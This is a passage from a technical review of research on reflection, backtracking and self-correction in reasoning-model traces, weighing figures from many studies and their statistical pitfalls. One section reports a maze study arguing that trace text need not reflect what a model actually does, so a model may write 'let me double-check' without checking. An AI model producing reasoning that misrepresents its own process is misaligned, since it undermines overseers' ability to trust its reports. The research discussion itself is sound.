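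Results from DeepSeek-R1 should address this objection, since the model is large and writes long traces. But the paper's main text puts its shift rate on mathematics between 0.00% and 0.25%, while two tables put it at about 5%. The higher rate is almost certainly correct, because one of the tables lists between 188 and 207 shifts among 4,000 traces at each temperature, and these counts reproduce the average in the other.

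The accuracy figures are a bigger problem. Across traces with and without shifts, R1 answered only about 53% of the MATH-500 questions correctly. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy for the full-size R1 on the hardest of the set's five levels.

A token limit probably explains much of the difference. In the R1 traces that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro released, seven attempts at one geometry problem each used exactly 900 tokens, which suggests they were cut off. Answer format looks less important, because the grading program accepted correct answers even when the output lacked the required tags.

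Some of the released traces are also missing their working. For one easy sum, R1 used several hundred tokens, but the saved output contains only the answer, 1600. These traces are counted as having no shift, and R1 got the sum right every time, which makes traces without shifts look more accurate. The cut-off may bias the comparison the same way, since a trace that changes course needs more room to finish. The R1 result is therefore poor evidence for the symptom view, and little evidence of how R1 behaves when it can finish its work, even though it agrees with the results for the other models.

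### Underthinking

Wang and colleagues studied R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, reasoning models with room to write long traces, on hard competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They propose that the models fail because they often drop a promising approach too soon, a fault they call underthinking. In this explanation, switching approaches is part of what goes wrong, whereas in the symptom argument it may be a sensible response to reasoning that has already gone wrong.

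The researchers counted switches by having Llama-3.3-70B search each trace for expressions such as "alternatively" and decide which ones marked a real change of approach. The text between two switches is a "thought". On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained 418% more switches than right ones and used 225% more tokens. That is about 5.2 times as many switches in about 3.3 times as much text, so the models switched roughly 60% more often per token when they answered wrongly. Extra length alone can't explain that higher rate, but difficulty might, because the models also switched more on harder questions and the researchers did not compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

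Frequent switching could simply mean that a model did not understand the problem, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the abandoned thoughts were correct. They gave two distilled versions of R1 the problem, one thought and the correct answer, and asked them to judge whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it the highest confidence score. By this test, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought.

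In one case, QwQ-32B-Preview began by identifying two equations as ellipses and setting them equal, which was a workable start. It abandoned this idea after 411 tokens, produced 24 more thoughts over another 7,270 tokens, and then guessed.

The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong trace comes after its first correct thought:

score = average over wrong answers of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ total tokens)

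The ellipse trace scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A wrong trace with no correct thought scores 0, since there was no good idea to abandon. The next table gives average scores as percentages.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 58.2 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 48.3 |
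| GPQA Diamond (science) | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 37.0 |

R1 is more accurate on all three sets, but its underthinking score is lower only on AIME. AIME has 30 problems, so if R1 answered each one once, its accuracy of 73.3% means that the score is an average over only eight wrong answers.

The judges' error rate is a more serious weakness. In a check on 90 thoughts, they wrongly accepted about 18% of the incorrect ones. If they make independent errors at that rate, the chance that they accept at least one of six incorrect thoughts in a trace is 1 − 0.818⁶, or 70%. For a trace with 25 incorrect thoughts, the chance is over 99%, and the underthinking score would typically be about 0.8. Errors on the same question are probably not independent, but the finding that most wrong answers contain a correct thought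 could still come largely from the judges' mistakes. The rival explanation, that many of these models switched because they had not found a workable approach, therefore remains open.

The underthinking score would not help a user decide whether to trust an answer, because it applies only to wrong answers and calculating it requires knowing the correct one.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *SmartSwitch* (2025) again found more underthinking in wrong answers and on harder problems, using a distilled R1 model and a threshold of 100 tokens. It faults frequent, hasty switching but treats switching itself as a normal way to leave an unproductive approach. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which tests whether models match their effort to the task, uses "underthinking" differently, to mean too little reasoning on a hard problem.

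Reasoning models can also make nearly the opposite mistake by returning to ideas they have already explored. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Marjanović and colleagues in which R1 repeatedly went back to earlier formulations of a problem. Such a trace may change course many times without trying anything new, so counting switches would not distinguish it from a trace that abandons good ideas.

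Switching also occurs in traces that succeed. *SteadyThought* (2026) trained models to persist once they reach a promising thought. After training, they switched less and wrote less on every dataset tested, while still reaching correct solutions. Some of the switches in their successful traces before training were apparently unnecessary, which is hard to explain if models switch only when their reasoning is failing.

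## The view that most reflection comes after the answer and changes little

Some researchers think that most reflection makes no difference to the answer, because a reasoning model often reaches its answer well before the trace ends and then generates thousands of tokens confirming it.

### Splitting a trace at its first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, Olympiad Bench and the AMC, an easier competition that leads to the AIME.

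Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and listed every line that gave a candidate answer, meaning a value that answers the question or is one trivial step away. If a problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, a line stating that N is 123,456 gives the candidate 456. A separate program judged whether each candidate was right by comparing it with the known solution. People who checked 426 candidates from 100 traces accepted about 94% of them, but this check didn't measure how many candidates gpt-oss-120b missed.

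Kang and colleagues call everything after the first candidate answer "reflection". They sort reflections into five types by comparing each candidate with the next. The examples below use the invented pencil problem, where the right answer is 19 and the slip in line 5 would have led to 39 if left uncorrected.

| From one candidate to the next | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 19, 19 | confirmatory |
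| Wrong, then the same wrong answer | 39, 39 | confirmatory |
| Wrong, then right | 39, 19 | corrective |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 39, 29 | none |
| Right, then wrong | 19, 39 | none |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer already reached, and for most models under 2% corrected it. Reflection took 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens (about 15% to 41% based on the paper's table of average token counts), but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidate answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) similarly reports that, across five models and five benchmarks, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer.

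This pattern may not extend far beyond mathematics. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. On every task, QwQ-32B first reached the right answer after writing, on average, at least 88% of its trace.

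### How little the answer changes

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because Kang and colleagues told the extractor to record every statement of an answer, including repeats. If a model writes "so the answer is 19" and then "therefore, 19", the second statement counts as a confirmatory reflection even though the model checked nothing.

Corrections also had limited room to raise accuracy, because most first candidates were already right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy averaged 81.2% for first candidates and 84.7% for final answers. That gain of 3.5 points is about 19% of the possible 18.8. For the other models, the share ranges from about 7% to 17%.

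Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without reflection. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points. They then added a second small model that reads only the question and lets Qwen3-8B continue to its third candidate if it predicts that reflection is likely to help. That version saved 24.5% of tokens and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

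These losses are modest for someone trying to save computing time but matter more to someone relying on the answers. On MATH-500, stopping at the first candidate lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the number of wrong answers.

The stopping experiment also helps check the extractor. The two methods give similar averages, with reflection appearing to add 3.5 points and its removal lowering accuracy by 3.8. The results differ more on individual datasets. On Olympiad Bench, Qwen3-8B's final answers were 7.6 points more accurate than its first candidates, yet stopping at the first candidate lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Some of those first candidates were probably incomplete or in the wrong form rather than mistaken, because Olympiad Bench answers can be expressions or sets of values. On AIME 2024, reflection appeared to add 0.4 points, but stopping lowered accuracy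 by 4.2, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped a trace too early.

Answers look much less stable when researchers make a model answer before its trace is finished. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every line and made the model answer immediately. They tested two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on AIME 2025 and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. In 20–33% of cases, the model gave the right answer at some cut but finished with a wrong one.

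That seems to conflict with the finding that written answers rarely change, but a forced answer may be only a guess. Qwen3's traces on AIME averaged about 370 lines, which gives a guess many chances to be right, and a random guess on a four-option GPQA question is right a quarter of the time. So some of these "lost" answers were probably guesses rather than conclusions the model had reached.

### More confirmation on easier problems

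Six of the eight models that Kang and colleagues tested produced more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on either year of the much harder AIME. Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidate answers on MATH-500 and about 4 on AIME. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easier problems. Most models do produce more candidate answers on easier problems, and a larger share of the trace follows the first candidate. But all eight models wrote more tokens after the first candidate on AIME, the harder benchmark, than on MATH-500. An updated DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 2,200 such tokens on MATH-500, half of its average trace, and about 3,450 on AIME 2024, roughly a quarter.

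In a set of questions of mixed difficulty, repeated confirmation could therefore correlate with right answers because both are common on easy questions. It would be weak evidence that any particular answer is right. A model can confirm a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and Kang and colleagues count both kinds of reflection as confirmatory.

### Why reflective traces are useful for training

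Gandhi and colleagues found that models learn better after training on examples of checking and backtracking. This result is puzzling if most reflection changes nothing, so Kang and colleagues varied the amount of reflection in training examples.

They started with traces that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut these traces at each of the first six candidate answers and had the original model write a final answer from each cut. They trimmed the resulting six training sets to 28 million tokens each. Because longer traces use more tokens, the set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems and the set cut at the sixth only 3,405.

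Kang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Both models did better with the longer traces, even though those traces covered half as many problems. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from training on traces cut at the sixth candidate instead of the first.

| Model that wrote the training traces | Total gain | From better first answers | From later reflection |
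|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

The extra reflection mostly taught the models to get the answer right the first time. Models trained on the Qwen3-8B traces also learned to write about 5,600 more tokens after their first answer, which added almost nothing to accuracy. With the DeepSeek-R1 traces, later reflection accounted for about 30% of the gain, so the result is less clear than the headline figures suggest.

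Kang and colleagues suggest that a model which keeps working after its first answer often tries other ways to reach it. Training traces with more reflection would then show more ways to solve the same problem, which would help with new problems. This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare reflections that try a new method with those that only repeat the old one.

They tested whether models learn to correct themselves from examples of successful correction. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace that turned a wrong answer into a right one and another that only confirmed a right answer. They built five training sets in which the share of corrective traces ranged from 0% to 100%. Raising the share made no consistent difference to accuracy and didn't improve correction. After a wrong candidate answer, the next candidate was right only about 4–6% of the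 time, whichever set the model had trained on.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

### Corrections before the first answer

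The main limit of this work is that it ignores every correction made before the first candidate answer, although more than half of every model's tokens came before that point. In the invented pencil trace, only line 7 gives a candidate answer, so the method would find no reflection, even though the trace backtracks, rechecks a product and repairs an error. The study also can't show that most reflection comes after the answer, because it doesn't count anything earlier as reflection.

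Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied reflection across the whole trace. They had GPT-5 label the reflective steps in four models' traces on mathematics problems and separate "rechecks" of earlier results from "rethinks", which change the strategy. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about 40–58% of reflective steps were rechecks, and 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

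Most rechecks before the first answer therefore also confirm earlier work. But the remaining 5–15% found an error, and a trace can contain many rechecks. At that rate, 20 rechecks would include one to three corrections, any of which might determine the answer. The figure also doesn't measure whether rethinks help. On graph problems, Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases fewer than 30% of self-checks caught an earlier error, but that could still include many useful checks.

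Early corrections may also be more successful than late ones. *FoE* (2026) separates a trace's first solution from its later ones. The researchers inserted prompts telling the model that it had made an error near the start. Within the first solution, models corrected the error 67.1% of the time and nearly always made a false correction otherwise. In later solutions, false corrections and refusals to correct became more common than real corrections. Because the researchers told the models about the error, the experiment measures whether models can correct a mistake, not whether they would notice it.

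Other evidence suggests that early mistakes usually go uncorrected. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) splits traces wherever the model writes "Alternatively" and finds that a wrong first section usually leads to a wrong final answer. Problem difficulty could explain some of this.

### "Wait" before and after the answer becomes likely

A model may effectively have found the answer before writing it down, or may write one down while still unsure. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (*Oops, Wait*, 2026) therefore used the probability the model gave to the correct answer to divide traces. They cut each trace at successive points, prompted the model for an answer and multiplied the probabilities of the correct answer's digits. For 42, this is the probability of 4 times the probability of 2 after 4.

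The probability often jumped instead of climbing steadily. Hwang and colleagues located the jump at the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" (typically "Wait, but in this case...") and one after it a "recall" (typically "Wait, but let me double-check").

This division helps explain why counts of "wait" are hard to interpret. A simple count combines rethinks, which may be frequent in a failed trace, with "wait"s that only confirm a result, which can be frequent in a successful one. In a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the average probability of starting a new paragraph with "wait" was 25.75% in wrong traces and 15.40% in right ones, though this comparison pools questions of different difficulty.

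The word "wait" is also more useful in some models than in others. Hwang and colleagues compared the distilled model, which learned from about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which learned from about 1,000. On questions the models answered correctly, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks. But a rethink by the distilled model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points in the answer's probability within the next 384 tokens. Hwang and colleagues suggest that s1.1-32B learned to write "wait" often from its smaller training set, but didn't learn when the word is useful.

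However, the labels depend only on position, so a "rethink" may not have changed the course of the model's reasoning. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. A user can't apply the division, because finding the jump requires knowing the correct answer.

### Traces that need not mean what they say

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University make a more radical claim in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They argue that the text of a trace can improve a model's answers without meaning what readers think it means. If so, a model may write "let me double-check" without checking anything.

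They tested this with mazes because a program can check every step of a maze search. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of steps from the start and estimated steps to the goal. It can leave a corridor and return to an earlier branch, so its traces contain a formal kind of backtracking.

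For a second group of models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each example had the correct path for its own maze but the search record of an unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training traces | Mazes without loops | Mazes that may have loops | Unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | not given | not given |
| From the same maze | 79.9 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
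| From a different maze | 83.3 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models in the last column trained on mazes that may have loops. In all three tests, models trained on the swapped traces did at least as well as models trained on the real ones, although they never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that traces need not be meaningful, and their experiment supports this. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning models, which learn from reasoning about the problem at hand, though the researchers report largely similar results after training the pretrained Qwen3-8B on their mazes.

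They also conclude that a valid trace is not a reliable predictor of a correct path, but their own figures seem to contradict this for models trained on real traces. The checking program rejects any trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives, so a valid trace should always come with a correct path. On mazes without loops, 79.9% of paths were correct, and 97.7% of those had valid traces. Validity was therefore an excellent predictor for that model, whose paths were correct only about 8% of the time when the trace was invalid.

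Reinforcement learning weakened the link between valid traces and correct paths. For the model trained on real traces from mazes that may have loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. When the trace was invalid, the chance of a correct path rose from about 20% to about 82%.

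## Whether the studies compare like with like

The evidence for the three views comes from different kinds of comparison. Some studies compare models, others pool traces from many questions, and a few compare one model's traces on the same question. A result from one kind of comparison often doesn't hold in another.

### Three comparisons

Some studies compare models, as Kim and colleagues did with reasoning models and ordinary ones. These studies show whether models that revise more are also more accurate. Other studies pool many questions, and their results may mostly reflect that models do worse on the questions that prompt revision. Wang and colleagues found more switches in wrong AIME answers than in right ones, but harder questions also produced more switches.

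Neither approach tells a reader which of two traces for one question to trust. Only a same-question comparison can do that.

Comparing models gives mixed results even within one study. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models alongside ordinary ones, mostly from the same families. The reasoning models corrected themselves much more often on all three text-only test sets but were more accurate on only one.

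| Test set | Self-correction, reasoning models | Self-correction, ordinary models | Accuracy, reasoning models | Accuracy, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 academic fields) | 44.5% | 7.1% | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 21.5% | 3.3% | 54.1% | 58.4% |

Reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in their training and output length, so even a consistent advantage for reasoning models would not show that revision caused it.

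### Rebuilding a pooled figure

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. These figures combine crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour. The paper's percentages for each task are enough to rebuild both, though the last digits of the counts are approximate.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Of these, right | Traces without a shift | Of these, right |
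|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1,015 | 204 | 82,185 | 7,857 |
| Mathematics | 8,467 | 1,215 | 311,533 | 101,871 |
| Rush Hour | 45,818 | about 0 | 274,182 | about 75 |
| Total | 55,300 | 1,419 (2.57%) | 667,900 | 109,803 (16.44%) |

Attempts at Rush Hour make up 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without one, so most traces with a shift are wrong simply because they come from Rush Hour.

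If traces with a shift were as accurate as other traces on the same task, only 5.2% of them would be right, because so many come from Rush Hour. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13.9 points between the two pooled figures, and differences within tasks account for less than 3.

The mathematics result still holds. Its raw gap of 18.4 points is larger than the pooled gap, but it falls to 8.3 points when the problem is held fixed, and that smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding which of two traces to trust.

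Pooling data from different models can distort a comparison even when it controls for the problem. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran their controlled analysis on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B separately and then on both together. The separate gaps were 8.3 and 5.3 points, but the combined gap was 14.6. Llama shifted more than three times as often as Qwen and was about 20 points less accurate. The combined regression had a separate baseline for each problem but apparently not for each model, so a shift partly indicated that Llama had written the trace.

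### Nine behaviours in 15 models

Nyandwi and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them reasoning models. Eight of the 15 took only text, and the other seven also took images. The models answered questions from six test sets, and GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent in each of 15,282 traces.

The table gives the lift of each behaviour in percentage points. The first two columns of figures pool models and questions. The last two give same-question results for the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

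| Behaviour | Text models, pooled | Image models, pooled | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the right facts or framework | +80.3 | +53.7 | +59.6 | +72.8 |
| Calibrated confidence | +79.6 | +72.2 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Noticing missing information | +52.7 | +62.0 | +18.7 | +15.8 |
| Keeping track of goals | +52.5 | +30.6 | +40.5 | +43.4 |
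| Citing evidence from the question | +49.1 | +34.9 | +29.9 | +26.8 |
| Planning | +26.3 | +6.6 | +12.0 | +13.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Hedging | −13.9 | −16.1 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Reasoning models show the last three behaviours much more often than ordinary models do. Calibrated confidence, or certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning, is about equally common in both. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning makes traces look more deliberate without favouring the behaviours most closely tied to correct answers.

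For the same-question test, each version of Qwen3-4B generated eight traces for each of 250 problems. For each problem, the researchers subtracted the accuracy of the traces without a behaviour from the accuracy of the traces with it, then averaged these differences across problems. A problem counted only if some of its traces showed the behaviour and others didn't. For self-correction in the reasoning version, 132 problems qualified, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference was 20 to 33 points. For hedging, 222 problems qualified, and the interval was −2 to +3 points.

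A matching test with images, on the mathematics set MathVista, gave +15.3 for self-correction and −1.7 for hedging in the reasoning version.

The measured penalty for hedging depends on which traces are compared. Hedging had a lift of −16.1 across all the image models, −30.2 within the reasoning models, and −24.8 within the ordinary models. The pooled penalty is smaller because reasoning models hedge more and are also more accurate, which hides part of the effect. The penalty nearly vanishes when traces for the same question are compared. This last result suggests that hedging is mostly a sign of a hard question and is little help in choosing between two traces, though it comes from one pair of models on one test set.

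Self-correction may also look better after the same adjustment. Its lift was +16.5 in the text reasoning models when questions were pooled, and +26.7 when the comparison was within the same question. If hard questions lead to both more corrections and more wrong answers, pooling questions would make self-correction look worse than it is. But the two figures cover different models and test sets, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

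### A judge that knows the answer

GPT-4o received the correct answer with each trace and had to record whether the trace reached it before labelling the nine behaviours. Its labels could therefore depend on whether the trace's answer was right, which would inflate any link between behaviour and accuracy.

The results for calibrated confidence suggest that this happened. By definition, a trace that expresses uncertainty about a weak argument is well calibrated, even if its answer is wrong. About 3,150 of the text traces had wrong answers, and GPT-4o found expressions of uncertainty in roughly 970 of them, but it marked fewer than 20 wrong traces as calibrated. It marked 84.7% of the correct traces as calibrated, and traces with that label had the right answer 99.6% of the time.

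GPT-4o probably treated a wrong answer as evidence against calibration, since it's hard to believe that models almost never expressed appropriate doubt when they were wrong. The lift of +79.6 is therefore poor evidence that a reader who doesn't know the correct answer could recognise calibrated confidence and rely on it.

Nyandwi and colleagues offer some evidence that the "calibrated" label reflects more than correctness. GPT-4o gave that label to only 3.4% of lucky guesses (right answers from bad reasoning), compared with 95.9% of sound traces. But GPT-4o also decided which traces were lucky guesses, and it could see the answer when it did so. The result suggests that a trace needed good reasoning as well as a right answer to be labeled calibrated, but it is not evidence that anyone could identify such a trace without seeing the answer.

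The researchers also trained probes to predict the labels from Qwen3-4B's internal activations. In the model's reasoning version, the probe for calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.775, and almost the same among traces with correct answers alone. The label therefore corresponds to something besides correctness. The researchers could not test the probes on traces with wrong answers because too few had the label.

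In a prompting experiment on GPQA, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 45.6% when it was instructed to express doubt at every step, a drop that could be chance. The share of its traces that GPT-4o marked as calibrated rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. This suggests that GPT-4o judged calibration partly independently of correctness.

The same experiment included a prompt that encouraged calibrated confidence, suitable knowledge and attention to missing information. This prompt raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 90.6%, while the doubting prompt lowered it to 80.2%. The share of calibrated traces rose by only 3.4 percentage points under the encouraging prompt, so calibration alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because each prompt changes several things at once.

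Knowing whether the final answer is right could also affect how a judge labels self-correction. When a model changes its mind, the judge may see a correction if the answer is right but confusion if it is wrong. In one published trace, a model working out which way a skater faces after a spin first answers west, changes to east, wavers again and ends with a wrong answer. Nyandwi and colleagues present this as an example of expressed uncertainty.

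GPT-4o's labels for self-correction had moderate to high agreement with those of three other models (kappa from 0.53 to 0.82). But agreement can't reveal a bias that all the models share. Relabelling the released traces with the answers hidden would show how much of the +26.7 remains.

They also report that, among 4,778 traces in which GPT-4o found at least one failure, those with a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. This result is weaker than it looks, because a trace that contains a real error and still reaches the right answer has usually corrected the error, so some association is almost guaranteed.

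### Larger models and an earlier stage of training

Self-correction seems to become less informative as models grow. On MathVista, its lift fell from +30.0 points for Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion parameters to +5.9 points for those with 32 billion. However, each figure pools a reasoning model with an ordinary model of the same size, and the difference between the two models changed with scale.

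At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning model corrected itself in 64.0% of traces and was right 72.0% of the time. The ordinary model corrected itself in 4.7% and was right 53.7% of the time. A trace with a self-correction therefore usually came from the more accurate model. Even if self-correction had no connection with accuracy within either model, pooling their traces would make those with a self-correction right about 12 percentage points more often than those without.

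At 32 billion parameters, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 83.3% and 81.7%, and the same calculation gives about +1 point. With these amounts subtracted, the lift falls from about 18 points to 5, which is roughly half the reported decline. These figures still don't control for differences between questions, because each model wrote only one trace per question.

The decline may also be weaker outside image problems. Self-correction still had a lift of about +14 in text models with 32 billion parameters on MATH-500. Nyandwi and colleagues found almost the same lift, +14.1, for seven frontier models from five companies on GPQA Diamond, while hedging had a lift of −23.2. They used only the responses that users can see, and again pooled models and questions.

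They also looked for the pattern earlier in training, using two checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both checkpoints had learned from example responses but had not yet gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. The reasoning checkpoint corrected itself in 34.5% of traces and hedged in 33.1%, while the ordinary checkpoint did each in 1.0%. Imitating examples was therefore enough to make these behaviours common in the reasoning checkpoint.

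Self-correction had a lift of +16.4 in the reasoning checkpoint and +20.6 in the ordinary one. The second figure is nearly meaningless because only about seven of the ordinary checkpoint's traces (1.0%) contained self-correction.

### How often each detector finds revision

When traces on the same question are compared, accuracy was 27 points higher with self-correction in Qwen3-4B's reasoning version, but 8 points lower with a shift in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Feng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found that more review went with lower accuracy. The researchers used different models and also counted different behaviours.

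Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, use a particularly sensitive detector. They collected 100 traces from Qwen3-8B on each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its extended reasoning switched off, then scored every line for backtracking. A line counts as a backtracking event if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

| Study | What counts | Traces | Share with at least one |
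|---|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | a change of plan after a cue word | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.6% |
| Cui and Ye | one answer option replaces another inside the model | Huginn-0125, multiple choice | 32% |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | any explicit revision of an earlier claim | text reasoning models, MATH-500 | 54.6% |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | a line scoring at least 50 or 60 | Qwen3-8B, AIME | 77–84% of right traces, 98–99% of wrong ones |
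| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | a line scoring at least 20, 30 or 40 | Qwen3-8B, AIME | 93–96% of right traces, over 99% of wrong ones |

Some of this range comes from differences in the models and problems. Nyandwi and colleagues found self-correction in 81.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces on MATH-500, close to the figures for the same model on AIME. Trace length also contributes to the range. The median AIME 2024 trace has 330 scored lines. If each line independently had a 1% chance of counting as an event, 96% of traces that long would contain at least one.

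When nearly every trace contains a revision, checking for one can't separate many correct traces from incorrect ones. On AIME 2024, with a threshold of 60, about 520 of 3,000 traces have no revision. About 97% of those are correct, against 68% of the rest. With a threshold of 20, only about 90 traces have no revision. Nearly all of those are correct, but the other 2,900 are correct 72% of the time, close to the overall 73%. These figures pool 30 problems, and the few traces without a revision may come mostly from easy problems.

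Changing the detector can also change the size of the gap. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared detectors on Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics traces at a temperature of 0.7. Traces that the judge labelled as containing a shift were 13.9 points less accurate than the others. When they instead counted every trace with a cue word, the gap was 4.0 points. A cue word often introduces a harmless check, so including those traces would weaken any link between shifts and wrong answers.

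That comparison needs caution because its shift rates don't match those in the rest of the paper. The judge's rate is 0.3% in the comparison but 2.2% in the main results, for the same model, task and temperature.

### Traces that run out of tokens

A token limit can make revision appear to lower accuracy even when it does no harm, because revision uses tokens and an unfinished trace normally counts as wrong.

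Suppose a model writes 200 traces for one question, half of them with a revision. With no token limit, 80% of each half would be right. But 30 of the 100 traces with a revision run out of tokens, compared with 5 of the others. If the unfinished traces would have been right at the same 80% rate but are scored as wrong, the measured accuracy would be 56% with a revision and 76% without. The token limit alone would produce a lift of −20 points. A same-question comparison can't remove this bias because all 200 traces are for the same question.

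The bias could be large in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, which limits mathematics traces to 750 tokens. About a third of the small model's mathematics answers were correct. For the limit to explain the whole controlled gap of 8.3 points, it would have to prevent about a quarter of the correct answers that traces with a shift would otherwise have reached. That is possible, but the published accuracy figures don't separate unfinished traces from wrong answers.

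Even a length limit that looks generous can turn right answers into failures. In Rezazadeh and Davoodi's data, 73.2% of AIME 2024 traces were right, and 49.9% of traces were longer than 8,000 words. Even if every shorter trace was right, they would account for only 50.1 of the 73.2 percentage points, so at least 46% of the longer traces must have been right too. Stopping the model at 8,000 words would have made those right traces count as failures, and nearly all traces of that length probably contain some revision.

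Discarding long traces instead of marking them wrong creates a different problem, because hard questions lose more of their traces than easy ones. Rezazadeh and Davoodi report that accuracy among the remaining AIME 2024 traces rises to 82.9% with a limit of 10,000 words, then falls to 71.9% when the limit is lowered to 8,000.

The accuracy figures can't be simple percentages of the remaining traces, because traces between 8,000 and 10,000 words make up 11.3% of the total but would have to supply right answers equal to 14.9% of the total. The researchers may have averaged accuracy over questions and scored any question with no traces left as zero.

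Nyandwi and colleagues gave their models higher token limits than d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did, but the limits varied. Text models were allowed 8,192, 16,384 or 32,768 tokens, depending on the family, so a long revision could use up one model's limit before it answered but fit within another's. They also excluded about 120 of 8,400 text responses because they failed to parse. If many of those were unfinished traces, excluding them would make revision look slightly better, though there are too few to change the main results much.

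## How timing, clustering and abandoned steps separate right traces from wrong ones

When nearly every long trace contains a revision, the presence of one does little to predict whether the answer is correct. It may be more useful to know how much revision a trace contains, when it occurs, and whether there was good reason to abandon an idea.

### Length and review within one question

Feng and colleagues tested ten reasoning models released in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems, from a collection called HARP, and 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond. The researchers measured each trace's length in characters and two ratios:

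review ratio = characters in review chunks ÷ all characters in the trace

failed-step fraction = failed nodes ÷ all nodes in the graph

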